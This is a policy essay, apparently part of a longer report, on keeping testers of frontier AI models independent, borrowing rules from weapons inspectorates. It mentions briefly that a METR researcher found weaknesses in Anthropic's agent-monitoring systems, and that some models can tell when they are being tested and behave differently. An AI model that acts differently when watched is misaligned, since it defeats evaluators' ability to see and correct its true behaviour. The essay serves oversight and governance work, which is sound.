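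*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine a developer's whole safety operation as well as its models. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

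Kalkar and colleagues discuss private "independent verification organisations", which a public body would license. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets such organisations earn an official designation, but developers don't have to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an annual independent audit. A draft federal bill would make CAISI the main licensing body. CAISI would then have to judge other evaluators' independence while its own staff faced requests to report informally to the White House.

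The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from an industry fee. This resembles the Gujarat trial, in which researchers chose the auditors and paid them from a central pool. But the fee would be optional, so a developer that disliked its auditor could presumably leave the scheme. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but one started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This fund would be simpler to set up, but the companies would have more influence over it.

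Charnock and colleagues discuss embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. In an early trial, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

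Evaluators embedded at AI developers do not yet fully control what they publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their report because it considered the data proprietary. At OpenAI, a team from the evaluator Apollo Research is allowed to describe how such removals affect its conclusions, but it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

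An executive order of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set a secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The centres' contracts restrict their other work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Security agencies would still make the final decision. In the weapons inspectorates, too, inspectors report what they found and governments decide what to do about it.

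### Loyalty and outside interests

To work for AI testers, the inspectorates' loyalty rules would have to cover companies in much more detail. A tester would own no shares in any developer, not test a former employer's models for a year, and report any discussions about a job as soon as they began. She would sign a declaration that she met these conditions before each test.

The Commerce Department could adopt such a rule for CAISI as an ethics regulation, with the agreement of the federal ethics office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, already prohibits many of its employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on a list it keeps. The British government could put similar terms in AISI's employment contracts. This is the easiest of the inspectorates' rules to adopt because neither government would need a new law or a developer's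 consent.

The main drawback would be a shortage of testers. Suppose a small agency has six people who can test safeguards against biological misuse. If two of them left a developer in the past year and a third owns shares in a rival that she cannot yet sell, only three can test that developer's next model. Replacements would be hard to find. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 documents that developers published about their models. Only 32% came from outside the companies, and the same evaluators kept reappearing. The rule should therefore let testers keep investment funds that hold shares in hundreds of companies, because one developer's performance would barely affect the funds' value.

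The ban on taking instructions from governments would work less well for AI testers. An IAEA inspector does not answer to her own government while she works for the agency, but testers at AISI and CAISI are government employees, and ministers can reasonably tell them which models to test first. A narrower rule would prevent ministers from changing scores or conclusions. Similarly, in British official statistics, ministers can influence what the government measures, but statisticians are responsible for the figures.

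### Nationality

The OPCW bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from challenge inspections. If CAISI copied this rule, its American staff could not test American models, which make up most of its work. The risk of bias towards a company also depends much more on a tester's employer than on their nationality.

A better equivalent would treat a developer's current employees, including those on leave, as its "nationals" and bar them from testing its models or its rivals'. Anyone could check this quickly from employment records. Both agencies could adopt the rule immediately with little disruption, because they are not known to use secondees from developers as testers. It would mainly restrict future recruits from programmes such as the US Tech Force. It would catch fewer biased people than the OPCW's rule, though, because someone can stop being a developer's "national" by resigning,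 which is much easier than changing citizenship.

Nationality matters more when an agency compares models from competing countries, as CAISI does with American and Chinese ones. CAISI could reassure foreign readers by asking someone from a country with less at stake, perhaps Singapore, to choose some of the tasks and check the conclusions. This would slow the work and might be impossible for classified tests.

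Governments may also use nationality rules to protect secrets. The American export order of June 2026 shut out all foreign nationals, however impartial they were. AISI cannot prevent such exclusions by changing its staff, since replacing a British tester with a Canadian would have made no difference.

### A limited right to object

Developers can already refuse a test, so a written right to object to individual testers would restrain them more than empower them. The OPCW's procedure is the better model. Under a similar rule, the agency would name its testers in advance, and a developer that did not object within 30 days would be treated as having accepted them. The developer could not object once the agency had given notice of a test.

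A developer that objects to a tester should have to give a reason. States may reject inspectors without explanation partly because an inspector could be a spy with legal immunity. AI testers have no such immunity, so prosecutors can charge one who steals trade secrets. A developer with sensitive evidence against a tester could show it in confidence to whoever decides the objection.

AISI and CAISI could include this procedure in their agreements with developers. It would cost little to run, but developers would also learn from the list of names whom to recruit or befriend. The procedure could also worsen the shortage of testers. In the agency with three available biologists, one successful objection would leave two. The agreements should therefore limit how many experienced people in one field a developer can exclude in a year, not counting people with a clear financial conflict.

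Developers' most reasonable worry is that a tester will learn their secrets and then join a competitor. Weapons inspection is a poor guide to this problem. Letting developers object to a particular tester, as states can object to weapons inspectors, would help only if the developer already suspected that tester. A strict duty of confidentiality and a temporary ban on similar work for a rival would be more useful.

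### Reporting repeated refusals

The director-general of each weapons inspectorate can report obstructive refusals to a council or board of governments. Similarly, AISI's director could be required to report them to a parliamentary committee, and CAISI's director to the relevant committees of Congress. Unlike the inspectorates' rules, this rule should specify what triggers a report. For example, the director might have to report within seven days if a developer withheld a model it had agreed to provide, or lost two objections in a year and still refused the testers.

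AISI and CAISI could adopt such a rule without developers' consent, although ministers or the Commerce Department would probably have to approve it. A fixed trigger would also protect the director, because a developer could not blame her personally for reporting it. However, some developers might stop cooperating, or agree to less in advance to reduce the risk of breaking a commitment.

Charnock and colleagues suggest smaller steps that could come first. A developer that denies an evaluator information should explain why, and serious disputes should go to its board or another oversight body. If that fails, evaluators should take particularly serious concerns to the government. They wrote this for private evaluators, for whom the government is the last resort. A government tester is already part of the government, and a parliamentary committee has no power to make a company hand over a model.

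The IAEA's board can refer cases to the UN Security Council. AI testing has nothing comparable, and the procedure would be even weaker if the refusal came from another government. A British committee could have complained when the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to let US testers go first, but it could not have summoned the officials responsible.

### Independent measurement

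Weapons inspectors bring their own instruments, choose items at random and require the operator to declare its figures before seeing theirs. AI testers can copy much of this. For example, a developer could send the agency its own time-stamped scores before the agency shared any results. Otherwise the developer could wait to see which dangerous abilities the testers had found and then claim it already knew about them.

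The closest equivalent to a seal is a cryptographic hash, a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would provide the hash of the tested checkpoint and later the hash of the released model. If they matched, the two files would be the same. The developer would still have to prove that its servers were running that file, which would require access to the servers or special hardware. The hashes also don't cover filters or hidden instructions outside the file.

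Testers can do some checks without the developer's help. After a release, an agency could buy ordinary access through an anonymous account and repeat a random sample of its harmless tasks. The developer would then have little chance to give the agency special treatment. Another institute could also run its own tests on the same checkpoint, as the OPCW does when it sends each sample to two laboratories.

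The Commission may be able to go further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, commented on draft rules for the Commission's evaluations. The draft would let the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the systems that run it and any level of access the developer gives its own employees. Evaluators would then depend much less on the developer's word. But Brundage and colleagues think auditors lack the technology to rule out serious deception by a company. They describe four levels of assurance and consider only the two lowest feasible at present.

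Independent measurement would cost more than the other rules in computing, secure offices and engineers' time. Developers would have to agree to the hashes and server checks, or a law would have to require them. The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on measurement. Two laboratories that measure the uranium in the same sample should get almost the same result, but two teams testing the same model can get very different results if one is better at eliciting its capabilities. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

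### A developer objects to two testers

Suppose a developer has accepted the procedure for limited objections. On day 0 the agency proposes a new biologist for its tests. On day 12 the developer objects because she owns $40,000 of shares in a rival. On day 20 it objects to a security specialist whom it accepted two years ago. He called the developer's filters weak in a report last year, and the developer says the report was unfair and drove customers away. On day 22 the agency gives notice of a new 21-day test, and the model arrives on day 25.

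The objection to the biologist should succeed because a damaging report could raise the value of her shares in the rival. Her declaration of interests is enough to prove the conflict, and the agency's director can decide the objection within a day. The agency should have noticed the problem before it proposed her. She can join later tests if she sells the shares, but until then she should not test the rival's models either.

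The objection to the security specialist should fail. He gains nothing if the developer does badly, and criticising companies is part of his job. If a developer could remove him for a critical report, his colleagues would learn to write gentler ones. The developer would have a better case if it could show he had ignored evidence in its favour or campaigned for a ban on its products.

The specialist's director should not decide this dispute, because she approved the report and also wants to keep the developer's cooperation. A retired judge with a technical adviser could decide it instead, with 14 days to read the report, the test records and the developer's complaint. If the judge rejects the objection on day 34 but finds that one score in the report was wrong, the agency publishes a correction and the specialist remains.

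Testing continues in the meantime. The biologist does not take part while the shares are in question, and the agency uses a colleague the developer has already accepted. If it has no other biologist, it could borrow one from another country's institute, provided the developer and both governments agree. The security specialist keeps working during the review. If he had to step aside whenever a developer complained, he would miss nine of the 21 days even though the complaint failed.

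The developer could still refuse to provide the model after losing, since the arrangement is voluntary. The agency would then report the refusal to the parliamentary committee, announce that it had not tested the model, and test the public version after release. An agreement could also forbid the developer from advertising a government test if it had excluded a tester without good reason.

### Testers from several countries

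No treaty yet gives countries a right to test AI models. They cooperate through a voluntary network called NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya (NAAIMES, 2026). The network's first guide to good practice is meant to help third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI, but it doesn't give anyone a right of access.

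A treaty would bind states, so the United States would have to pass a law requiring its developers to admit the testers, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention pass laws that bind chemical companies. If Anthropic then refused, the other members could hold the American government responsible. The White House would also breach the treaty if it asked a company to keep a model from the testers.

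The nationality rule would also become more useful. Testers from the developer's country and its main competitor could run tests and comment on the draft, while people from other countries wrote the conclusions. Each government would probably insist on a right to object to individual testers, if only to keep out spies. With enough countries involved, the treaty organisation could replace an excluded tester more easily than CAISI can now.

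Having more countries on the team would not guarantee more independent results. Adan and colleagues found that in each of the network's three joint exercises, the institutes leading the exercise also ran the models. Suppose one team has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a second, equally good team works separately with its own methods, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second team repeats the first team's tests, the chance stays close to 40%. A treaty should therefore require at least two teams to design and run their own tests before they see each other's results.

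Any treaty organisation would be short of time, because developers release new models every few months or even weeks. The organisation would have to settle objections to testers well in advance and give all teams access at the same time. The American executive order asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days with the most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. A treaty could build on this by opening the same period to all its members.

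The United States has little reason to accept this while it has the leading developers and can see their models first. It might agree if China opened its unreleased models to the same testers. Both governments would then worry about theft, so the testers would probably have to work at a guarded site in the developer's country and leave the weights there. The host government would control the building, the visas and the electricity, so testers would still depend on its cooperation, as IAEA inspectors do.
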